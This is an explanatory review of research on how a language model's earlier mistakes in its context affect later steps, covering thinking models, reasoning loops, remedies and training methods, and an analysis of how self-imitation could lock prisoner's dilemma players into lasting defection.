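Thinking can also help a model find mistakes in finished reasoning. On a test where models must find the first wrong step, the thinking version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 50.8% of the time on word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the non-thinking version. On multi-step arithmetic, the task closest to a running sum, they scored 76.4% and 76.0%.

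Other evidence is mixed. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes thinking models that often gave the right final answer even though a planted error had corrupted their chain of thought. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), however, thinking models that had reached a correct answer became much less likely to keep it as they continued reasoning. Some of that decline would happen by chance, because the first correct answer in a long chain can be a lucky one. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that errors near the start of chains of thought from an early training run typically carried through to the end. However, the 601 chains it examined had all ended in a wrong answer, so the sample excluded every chain that recovered.

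In the single-turn sums, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time over 2,176 additions, which implies about one uncorrected mistake in every 9,800 steps under the constant-error baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same success rate over 120 additions, which implies about one in 540. These figures show how rarely a slip survives to the end, but they are weak evidence of how a slip affects later steps, because most of the successful chains may have contained none.

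### Reasoning that goes round in circles

Thinking models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open thinking models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

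Loops were common when the software always picked the most likely token and mostly disappeared when it chose more randomly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Loops were more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B, another distilled model, looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

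In one case, a model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again. From the outside, this looks just like self-conditioning.

Pipis and colleagues explain most of it without any influence from the earlier mistakes. They suggest that the model has learned its task imperfectly, and that the same weakness shows whenever it comes to a similar point. Suppose that in the training data the right next step has a probability of 70% and an easy but useless step, such as restating a known fact, has 30%. If the model can't tell the right step from four other plausible ones, it spreads the 70% over all five:

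probability of each hard step = (1 − p) / n = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

The useless step remains the most likely option at 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The model loops even though repeating the step doesn't make it more likely.

The researchers do describe one effect that resembles self-conditioning. As a model repeats a passage, it becomes more confident that the passage will come again, which they call a catalyst for loops that start for other reasons. But the text alone doesn't make every model get stuck. When they had QwQ 32B, the model OpenThinker3 1.5B had learned from, continue the smaller model's reasoning from just before it got stuck on another problem, QwQ made substantial progress.

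A loop in a thinking model is therefore weak evidence that its mistakes cause further mistakes. A persistent weakness produces repeated errors by itself, like the hard runs in the earlier clustering example. Measuring the extra effect of earlier failed attempts would require comparing how often the model errs at the same decision point with and without those attempts in its context.

### How often thinking models recover

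Planted errors and loops say little about how thinking models handle the ordinary mistakes they make. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking and non-thinking versions of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 responses for faults such as invalid logic, skipped steps and factual errors. The researchers then calculated

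recovery rate = share of correct answers among responses with at least one fault

| Benchmark | Thinking models | Non-thinking models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual logic) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
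| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as non-thinking models on three benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. Even at their best, they got most questions wrong once a mistake had appeared.

The "recovery rate" includes correct answers that involved no recovery. Every lucky guess counts as a recovery, because the list of faults includes reaching a correct answer by wrong reasoning. The list also includes skipping necessary steps, so a model that jumps straight to the right answer is counted as having recovered. On LogiQA2, the non-thinking models took shortcuts in 34.2% of responses and the thinking models in 20.3%, and Nyandwi and colleagues say that these shortcuts tended to work. The reversal on this benchmark probably occurs because quick judgements suit the task, and has little to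 do with how well thinking models repair mistakes.

GPT-4o also had the correct answer when labelling the responses, which may have led it to look harder for faults in wrong ones. That would lower the recovery rate for both groups. The two groups also go wrong on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the thinking models made logical errors in more of their responses than the others (51.1% against 41.4%), but did better overall because they recovered from more of them.

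The same study also controlled for problem difficulty by having Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 maths problems eight times and comparing its attempts at the same problem. With thinking, attempts in which the model corrected itself were 27 percentage points more accurate than attempts in which it didn't, compared with a gap of 8 points without thinking. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that training to reason makes self-correction more useful as well as more frequent.

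Recovery in a long project can also depend on outside feedback. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend the same program step by step. Automatic tests checked each step, and a model that failed had one chance to fix its code. GPT-5 got furthest and recovered most often, but some smaller models that didn't get as far also recovered well. Unlike the running-sum task, this setup alerts the model when something is wrong.

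### When the wrong answer is there to copy

The clearest evidence that reasoning models do not fully resist the effect of earlier mistakes comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Sinha and colleagues include among their thinking models. Its accuracy on Nam and colleagues' geometry test fell from 65% to 38% after two copies of a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which also reason before they answer, lost 22 to 30 points on graduate-level science questions after Cheng and colleagues showed them a single failed attempt.

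The geometry test gives the model an answer to copy, whereas old totals are useless in the running sum, so these results don't directly contradict the running-sum experiment. Thinking may protect a model from a general drift towards errors but still leave it open to copying a particular answer.

The tasks also differ in how likely the model is to get the answer right by itself. Adding one number to a total is easy for a model that can write out the steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the geometry questions wrong a third of the time even in a fresh conversation, and GPT-OSS was wrong on about half of the science questions. If thinking protects a model by giving it an answer that doesn't depend on the history, the protection should be strongest where that answer is reliable. On a hard question, the reasoning may start from the wrong answer in the context and end up justifying it.

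This would explain why the same kind of training appears to give complete protection in one experiment and little in another. It's still a hypothesis, since no experiment has varied the difficulty of the step for a thinking model while keeping the planted mistakes the same. If it is right, an agent that thinks before each action would be protected from its earlier mistakes on routine steps but not on difficult decisions, where they do the most damage.

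The evidence is also getting old. There seems to be no published test of self-conditioning on the models released in autumn 2026. Şenol's study is among the newest on long dialogues, but it included no thinking models. The thinking models in the experiments with planted answers date from 2025. Since then, models have become much better at long tasks, so they probably make fewer first mistakes. A few hundred runs with the rewritten histories could test whether a first mistake also does less damage in a new model.

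## Does removing the errors, or training on them, end the effect?

Researchers have tried changing what the model reads and changing the model itself. Their results suggest that copying an earlier wrong answer is a habit models learn in training, and that a modest amount of different training can reduce it rather than just hide it. Repairing a mistake the model made itself seems to be a separate skill that is harder to teach.

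### Dropping the older turns

The simplest remedy is to stop showing the model its earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tried this on the running-sum task with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows.

A small window limits how long a mistake stays in view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of error when it sees no mistakes and a 30% chance when it sees at least one. After a mistake, the context is clean again once the model has given as many correct replies in a row as the window holds. The chance of doing that straight away is

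0.7^W

for a window of W turns. That is 49% for two turns, 17% for five and less than 0.1% for twenty.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing mistakes, because a smaller window also shortens the context, and the smaller models are somewhat less accurate on longer contexts regardless of mistakes. Replacing the wrong totals with correct ones is a cleaner test, but it requires knowing the right answers.

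A window also discards everything outside it. This does no harm in the running-sum task, which needs only the dictionary and the latest total. But an agent that worked out at turn 3 which folder holds the invoices would have to work it out again at turn 30. Lower scores on Li and colleagues' coding tasks suggest that deleting only the model's replies also loses useful information. A window doesn't stop errors from propagating either. If the latest total is ten too low, the model continues from that total. A verified summary of the task would correct it, but something other than the model has to keep that summary.

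### Checking and voting

Another option is to leave the history alone and ask the model to check it. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their last total at each turn, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the new number. Gemma3 models with chain of thought did better in the early turns, so checking can interrupt a series of mistakes.

The improvement didn't last, because checking takes more work as the run goes on. A model that recalculates everything at every turn does 5,050 additions over 100 turns instead of 100. Gemma3's reasoning also had to stay in the history, so the context window filled up sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, because they made new mistakes when recalculating.

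Majority voting, which keeps the most common of several replies, takes more computation but doesn't lengthen the context. Even when the samples used about as many tokens as a chain of thought would, Gemma3 12B with voting was less accurate than a larger model answering immediately.

If nine samples in ten are right, the most common of five samples is right about 99% of the time, so voting should remove nearly all mistakes that are just unlucky draws. Since it didn't, the correct total usually can't have been the model's most likely reply on the turns where the model failed. A history of wrong totals could cause this, and so could a sum that is too hard to do in one go. The difficulty of the sum is probably the main reason in the version where the user named two words per turn.

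### Whether to keep the failed attempt

Deleting a failed attempt also deletes the evidence that it failed. Some agent developers therefore argue for keeping failures in the context, so that the model sees them and tries something else.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether removing errors helps. In one experiment it cites, on models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call raised the chance of repeating the call from 6% to 54%. Having the software describe the failure removed about three quarters of that increase. But the models repeated the call most often when they retried from a context without the failed attempt, presumably because they could not know it had failed.

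Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the advice about what to do next the same and varying how it reached the model. The software either added the advice to the tool's error message, deleted the failed call and described it in a note, or kept the call and put the note in a new user message. When the failed call was deleted, Llama models had severe trouble stopping when an error couldn't be fixed and they should have told the user. Keeping the call and adding a new message avoided this problem. In artificial tests, it did about as well overall as deleting the call, though it wasn't best for every model.

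The researchers then built this method into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 tasks in which some failures give no error message.

These results measure recovery from one failure, not the effect of a history full of mistakes. Many of the failures, such as a server being briefly unavailable, are not the model's fault. The note also includes advice on whether to retry, which may account for most of the gains.

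A failed action in the context doesn't always lead a model to repeat it, which complicates the imitation explanation. When a temporary failure appeared only in the tool's message, the right move was to make the same call again, but five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases.

Woo and colleagues also cite a study that took a wrong claim from the model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 points on maths and logic problems. This fits the blind spot that Tsui measured, and it suggests that presenting the model's earlier work as someone else's could be an easy remedy. That may backfire, since models tend to adopt wrong answers that users suggest.

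### Training with planted errors

None of these remedies changes the model's weights. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model saw only the question in the ordinary version, but their version also planted a wrong answer in the conversation, so the model got no reward for copying it. They trained the models on 3,370 school science questions or 2,660 questions about what people think and feel, then tested them on similar questions and on four other benchmarks.

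They report that models trained with planted errors did better than models with ordinary training, by a relative 43% when the context contained the assistant's earlier mistakes and 60% when the mistake came from the user. The table shows their scores averaged over all six benchmarks. The context contained three copies of a wrong answer in every column of figures except the first.

| Model | Untrained, nothing planted | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
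|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 41% | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 41% | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 52% | 53% | 62% |

These averages give a gain of about 38%, a little less than the 43% reported. Some of the paper's scores are also identical to the last digit across conditions that should differ, so small differences deserve little weight. It is still clear that ordinary training hardly helped the two Qwen models, while training with planted errors recovered most of what they had lost.

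The recovery was uneven, however. Qwen3 4B gained about 18 points on the social questions and nothing on the science and knowledge questions. It had little to regain on two of the three science and knowledge benchmarks. On the third, GPQA Diamond, which it found hardest, the trained model still copied wrong answers. It got 45% right on a first attempt with nothing planted and only 18% after three copies of a wrong answer.

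After training with planted errors, Gemma-2 got 34% right on the same test with three wrong answers in the context, but only 14% on a clean first attempt. If it had learned to ignore the planted answer, the two scores should be about the same. If it had learned to avoid that answer, it would be guessing among the other three options, which gives 33%. Training may therefore have taught Gemma-2 to treat any answer in the context as wrong. That rule would be harmful in normal use, where most of a capable model's earlier answers are right. Testing it with correct answers planted would show whether it had learned to ignore planted answers or to avoid them.

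Training on just a few thousand questions made the models copy much less, and the change carried over to benchmarks they hadn't trained on. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying is a fixed consequence of predicting the next word. It doesn't settle whether the effect in the running sum is such a consequence, since that task has no answer to copy.

### Ignoring a mistake and repairing one

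Nam and colleagues also had the trained models answer each question three times with their own previous attempts, including mistakes, in view. The benefit mostly disappeared. By the third attempt on GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5 3B reached 41.9%, against 40.9% after ordinary training, and Qwen3 4B reached 54.0%, against 53.0%. Gemma-2 gained 8 points, but the habit of avoiding earlier answers would also help a model that gets several tries. On questions about social situations, the differences were two points or less for all three models.

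A model's own mistakes fall mostly on questions it can't answer. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, so the model gets 50% right overall. If an experimenter plants wrong answers at random, a model that learns to ignore them gets back to 50%.

Now take only the questions that the model got wrong on its first try. Nine in ten of them are hard, so its chance of getting one right on a second try is

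0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

even if the first answer has no influence on it at all. Learning to ignore earlier answers can't raise the score any further. To do better, the model would have to work out what went wrong, or know more than it did before.

Nam and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that a model's own mistakes may influence it more strongly because they are answers it already finds plausible. Their training restores the ability a model had before the bad context, which helps when a user supplies a wrong answer. In a long run of the model's own work, the training helps only on steps the model could otherwise have done correctly.

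### Training text that contains corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that training text contains few corrections, partly because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing.

Researchers tested whether it helps to train models on mistakes followed by corrections. They used school-level maths problems written by a program, so they could be certain which steps were wrong and which were right. In the altered training text, some steps began with a mistake, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. The typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before the quantities it depended on were known. They compared models trained from scratch on the same amount of text with and without such mistakes.

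The models trained on text with mistakes and corrections did better, especially on problems longer than any in their training. When each step in the training text had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78% to about 95%. The models didn't learn to make mistakes more often from reading them. When the chance of a mistake at each step was 20%, they used the correction marker less than 0.3 times per problem, because the right step was still the most likely at every point.

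Ye and colleagues also tried something close to removing errors from the context. In a model trained only on correct solutions, the internal activations often indicated that the step the model had just begun was impossible. The researchers used this signal to delete the step and have the model try again. Accuracy on the same problems rose only from 78% to 80%, so retrying was not a substitute for training the model to correct mistakes. The detector was 99% accurate over all steps but caught only about 60% of the model's real mistakes.

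The next test was whether a model already trained on correct solutions could learn to correct mistakes later. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights didn't significantly improve the model. Retraining all the weights did, but took about as much computation as the original training. On these problems at least, a model can learn to correct mistakes, but light fine-tuning after the original training isn't enough.

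The study's result is far from certain to hold for larger models. The problems were artificial and contained essentially one type of mistake, and each mistake occurred within a single solution and was corrected immediately. In the later multiplication experiment, training on planted mistakes didn't teach models to correct their own, so the result may not transfer.

### Starting from the model's own mistakes

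If planted mistakes are a poor substitute, the obvious alternative is to train on mistakes the model has really made. The difficulty is that a good model makes few of them on its training problems. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the learning signal depends on how much the rewards vary, which for a problem the model solves with probability p is

√(p × (1 − p))

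At p = 0.95 this is 0.22, less than half its maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. If all the sampled answers are right, the model learns nothing.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, got around this by training a model to continue from partway through its own rare wrong answers. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer each of 7,500 maths problems 128 times, and picked out 2,147 that it got wrong between one and seven times. For each of these, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at a point from which the model would succeed about half the time. They then trained the model to finish these openings correctly.

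The model's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems gave only 40.7%, and training on an equal number of harder problems gave 44.0%.

The researchers then had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own answers, either a right one or a wrong one, to measure how much the opening affected it. They used 131 questions that every model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

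| Model | From the question alone | After a wrong opening | After a right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on its own failures | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Training on harder problems made the model better but also more dependent on how its answer began. The gap between a right and a wrong opening grew from 32 points to 36. Training the model on its own failures cut the gap to about 19 points. The choice of training examples can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of earlier text.

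The model trained on its failures also gained less from a good start. By these figures, it beats the untrained model only if more than about 36% of openings are wrong. That was true on these questions, where both models failed about half the time. On easier work, where most openings are right, a model trained this way might be worse at building on them. Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild and say it needs more study. Their evidence comes from one small model solving maths problems, and the mistakes are in the answer it is still writing, not in earlier turns.

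*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends the approach to agents that work over many turns. Li and Cai first measured how well Qwen3-8B recovers without help on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, with GPT-5.6 Terra judging each step. About 84% of the runs contained an error, and the model later recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any, and in 3.4% of such runs on the harder benchmark. Some of those errors may have been impossible to correct, since a tool call can make changes that no later call can undo.

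Their training method identifies points where a run went wrong, either because it diverged from a more successful run with the same beginning or because the agent was repeating itself without making progress. The software restores the task to its saved state at that point, and a stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The agent then continues with its mistakes still in its context. If it does better than the original run, training reinforces the new actions. The hint is removed for the weight update, so the model has to learn to respond to the mistakes themselves.

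Li and Cai report that their method gets better average results than other training methods on both benchmarks. It requires saving and restoring the environment, which is easy in a simulation but much harder with a real inbox or a live database, where an agent's mistakes matter most.

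## How one erratic move can become lasting defection

The software around an agent can sometimes restore a task to the point before a mistake, but a player in a repeated game cannot take back a move, because the other player has already seen it and may respond. One odd move can therefore do lasting damage even if the player who made it never makes another. A player that also imitates its own past moves could make the damage worse.

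### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's points under a common set of payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and see all the earlier moves, so a player who defects now may do worse later.

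Game theorists call accidental moves noise. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) represent it as a small chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended, in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. In a language model, noise can come from the software, which usually picks the model's words partly at random. If two models each have a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round, about 87% of their 100-round games will contain at least one accident.

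In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered this rule in the two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, and it won both.

Generous tit-for-tat is the same, except that the player sometimes cooperates after its partner has defected. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that against a partner who responds only to a player's last move, the player can always find a best reply that depends only on that same move. This leaves little to check besides always cooperating, always defecting and alternating between the two. If the partner forgives a defection with probability q, the average points per round are

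always defecting: 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

alternating: (5 + 3q) / 2

Defecting earns no more than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as q, the probability that the partner forgives a defection, is at most 1/3. Forgiving a third of the time is therefore the most generous a partner can be without giving the other player a reason to defect.

Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) calls this rule Pavlov and reports that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

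A player using grim trigger cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects for the rest of the game. Definitions differ on whose defection counts. In Baek and colleagues' version, any departure from mutual cooperation triggers permanent defection, including the player's own slip. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which tests language models against such strategies, counts only the opponent's defection.

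### One accident between two identical players

Suppose two players use the same rule and cooperate until player A defects by accident in round 3. Each cell below gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Rule used by both | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Average each from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C | 2.5 |
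| Grim trigger, any defection | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, a typical run | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C | 3 |

Under tit-for-tat, B copies A's defection, A copies B's, and the two alternate defections indefinitely, each getting 5 in one round and 0 in the next. Under grim trigger, if a player's own defection also counts as a trigger, both players defect permanently after A's slip. If only the partner's defection counts, A still cooperates in round 4 while B retaliates, so permanent mutual defection starts one round later.

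Win-stay lose-shift recovers because both players return to cooperation at the same time. A earned 5 in round 3 and defects again, while B earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

With generous tit-for-tat, each defection has a 2/3 chance of bringing a defection in reply, so the average number of further defections is

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2

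When one player defects, the pair earns 5 points that round instead of 6. When both defect, the pair loses four points. An accidental defection therefore loses the pair three points on average under generous tit-for-tat and five under win-stay lose-shift, even though win-stay lose-shift always recovers within two rounds.

In a long game, a second accident under tit-for-tat is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to turn the alternation into mutual defection. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculated how often players cooperate with a copy of themselves over an endless game in which accidents are very rare. Win-stay lose-shift players cooperate all the time, tit-for-tat players half the time and grim trigger players never. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose each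 move by tossing a coin.

Recovery also depends on whether the players move at the same time. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who take turns and see the other's latest move before choosing their own. In this game, two win-stay lose-shift players fail to recover from an accident, and each ends up defecting in two moves out of three. Two players using a rule called Forgiver, which defects once after the partner defects and then cooperates again, recover within three rounds. When the players move at the same time, two Forgiver players instead alternate between cooperating and defecting after an accident, as tit-for-tat players do. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, show that with turn-taking and accidents, every rule they study that keeps cooperation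 stable involves some randomness. An experimenter who shows a language model its partner's move before asking for its own has therefore set up a different game from the simultaneous one, and the model needs a different rule to recover.

### A player that copies its own record

So far, all the lasting defection has come from the rules alone, without self-conditioning. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) describes a rule called Repeat, under which a player copies its own last move whatever its partner did. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player keeps defecting and gets 5 points a round while the other gets 0.

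A language model would probably follow its record less strictly. Suppose a player has a 2% chance of defecting after it has cooperated and an 80% chance after it has defected. These invented numbers fit the two-state model of clustered errors, which gives

long-run share of defections = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) = 9%

mean length of a run of defections = 1 / 0.20 = 5 moves

The player would defect 2% of the time without the imitation. With it, a 100-round game contains fewer than two runs of defection on average, but each run lasts several rounds.

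This player ignores its partner, so retaliation can't prolong its runs of defection. Defection can become permanent when the player responds to its partner as well as to itself. Suppose that in each round it copies its own last move half the time and its partner's last move half the time, and that its partner plays tit-for-tat. If the player defects by accident, the partner retaliates in the next round, and in that same round the player has a 1/2 chance of copying its own defection. If it does, both have defected, and from then on they have only defections to copy.

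If the player instead copies the partner's cooperation, it cooperates while the partner retaliates. In the round after that, the partner cooperates again. Half the time the player copies its own cooperation, and the two are back to normal. Otherwise it copies the retaliation and defects against a cooperating partner, which is where it started. The chance x that the accident ends in lasting mutual defection is therefore

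x = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) × x, so x = 2/3

If the player copies its own move with probability s instead of one half, the same steps give x = 1/(2 − s). Even a player that copies itself one time in ten ends up in mutual defection after 53% of its accidents. Two pure tit-for-tat players would alternate and average 2.5 points each. A little self-imitation stops the alternation, but more than half the time it leaves the pair with 1 point each. Akin shows more generally that if either player mixes tit-for-tat with Repeat, the game always settles into mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

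Mutual defection lasts until one player cooperates by accident and this leads both back to cooperation. If each player has a 1% chance of making the wrong move, such an accident happens about once in 50 rounds. It restores mutual cooperation two times in three if the imitator slipped and one time in three if its partner did. Mutual defection between these two therefore lasts about 100 rounds on average, compared with five moves for the imitator that ignored its partner. A single slip could determine the outcome of most rounds in a typical experiment.

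A partner using grim trigger also turns one slip into lasting defection, but more simply. The partner defects in every round after the first slip, so an imitator that drifts back to cooperating scores 0 each time, compared with 1 if it defects. A player that cares about its score should therefore defect too, and imitation isn't needed to explain the mutual defection that follows.

### Weak imitation and misleading logs

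Weaker imitation leads to erratic play instead of long runs of defection. A player with a 10% chance of defecting after cooperating and a 40% chance after defecting defects in about 14% of rounds. In a 100-round game, it has about nine runs of defection, most of them one move long. It defects against a partner that has not defected and returns to cooperating for no visible reason, so its play matches none of the four rules.

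Someone who reads only the log of the game could mistake the strong imitator for a fairly generous tit-for-tat player, although it ignores its partner's moves. Its tit-for-tat partner copies its moves one round late, so the partner's last move is always the imitator's own move from two rounds earlier. The imitator has a 2% chance of defecting after its own cooperation and an 80% chance after its own defection, so it defects 4% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 64% of the time after its partner has defected.

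Human players also seem to follow their own record. In the group games in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, participants tended to cooperate more if they had cooperated in the previous round, whatever the others had done. But the researchers pooled all the participants, and the same pattern would appear if some people were just more cooperative than others. This problem also made clusters of errors in agent runs hard to interpret. A player's failure to match a named rule is also weak evidence that they are imitating their own earlier moves. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* found that people behaved in ways resembling tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift but did not use these rules consistently.

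### Why a game differs from a running sum

A model that distrusts its earlier totals in the running-sum task can in principle start the sum again. It cannot undo a defection in round 3 of a game, because the points are already lost and the partner, having seen the defection, may respond to it in the next move.

A good player therefore has to pay attention to its own past moves. A tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move, so the player can predict exactly what the partner will do next. Glynatsi and colleagues extend the point to partners with longer memories. If the partner responds to a player's last n moves, the player can find a best reply by looking only at those n moves. An earlier answer in the sum at best saves work, whereas a player in the game needs its earlier moves to choose the next one well.

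It is also less clear what counts as a mistake. After an accidental defection, a player that expects retaliation might defect again to avoid getting 0. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) describe a player's continued defection after its own deviation as self-defence in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, a study of a related kind of game. Whether to keep defecting depends on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, the player does better to cooperate and accept one round at 0, because the partner then returns to cooperating and the player gets 3 a round instead of 1. A grim-trigger partner will never cooperate again, so defecting is right. If the accident follows unbroken cooperation, the context looks the same with either partner.

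A player can restore cooperation more easily if it knows its defection was an accident. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a rule in which a player normally uses tit-for-tat but switches to its opposite for a time after recognising its own error. The player doesn't have to judge whether its partner meant to defect. Two players using plain tit-for-tat could also end their alternating defections if the one who defected by accident cooperated after the first retaliation.

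A language model may not have the information it needs to recognize its own defection as a mistake. Its context shows that it defected in round 3, but nothing marks the move as an accident, just as nothing marked "Sydney" as a wrong answer. If the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, the model also can't check why it made the move. It may then treat the defection as deliberate and produce reasons to keep defecting.

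Removing the model's earlier replies could make matters worse. If a limited context window or a neutral placeholder hides the accidental defection but keeps the partner's retaliation, the partner seems to have defected without cause. The model can no longer see that its own mistake provoked the retaliation, so it loses its reason to forgive.

### What edited histories can show

An experimenter can't tell imitation from strategy by reading a log, so they have to change the history, as in the tests with planted totals. One way is to give the model a record of many rounds of mutual cooperation, rewrite only the last round and ask for the next move. In the three useful edits, the model defects alone, both players defect, or the partner defects alone. The table gives the next move under each rule. The own-record imitator has the 2% and 80% chances from the earlier example.

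| Rule | Own defection, partner cooperated | Own defection, partner defected | Partner's defection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect (67%) | Defect (67%) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger, any defection | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger, partner's defection only | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
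| Own-record imitator | Defect (80%) | Defect (80%) | Cooperate (98%) |

A single edit to the game history is not enough to show that a model is imitating itself. If the model defects again after its own defection met cooperation, it could be imitating itself, playing win-stay lose-shift, or playing the version of grim trigger that any defection sets off, including the player's own. If both players defected, a win-stay lose-shift player returns to cooperating, while the other two keep defecting. If only the partner defected, an imitator keeps cooperating, while a grim-trigger player defects. Of the three strategies, only self-imitation leads to defection in the first two cases and cooperation in the third.

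The two versions of grim trigger differ only in the first column. A player triggered by any defection will defect for the rest of the game after one slip of its own, even if its partner cooperates in every round. From the outside, this is very hard to distinguish from strong self-conditioning. A player triggered only by its partner's defections goes straight back to cooperating after a slip.

A player that always defects would give the same three answers as the any-defection grim-trigger player, so the experimenter also needs to test an unedited history of mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat and the partner-only grim trigger also give the same three answers as each other. To tell them apart, the experimenter can put the partner's defection several rounds back, with mutual cooperation since then. The tit-for-tat player will cooperate, while the grim-trigger player will still defect.

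Real players may mix rules, as in the example of the player that copied itself half the time. Comparing histories that differ only in the model's own last move allows for this. For a given move by the partner, let

own-move effect = chance of defecting after own defection − chance of defecting after own cooperation

The effect of a player's own last move on its next one is zero for tit-for-tat, whatever the partner did. For win-stay lose-shift, it is +1 if the partner cooperated and −1 if the partner defected. For the any-defection grim trigger, it is +1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if the partner defected. It is +0.78 in both cases for the strong imitator and +0.5 in both for the player that copies itself half the time. With imitation, then, the effect should be positive after either of the partner's moves, which none of the four rules produces by itself.

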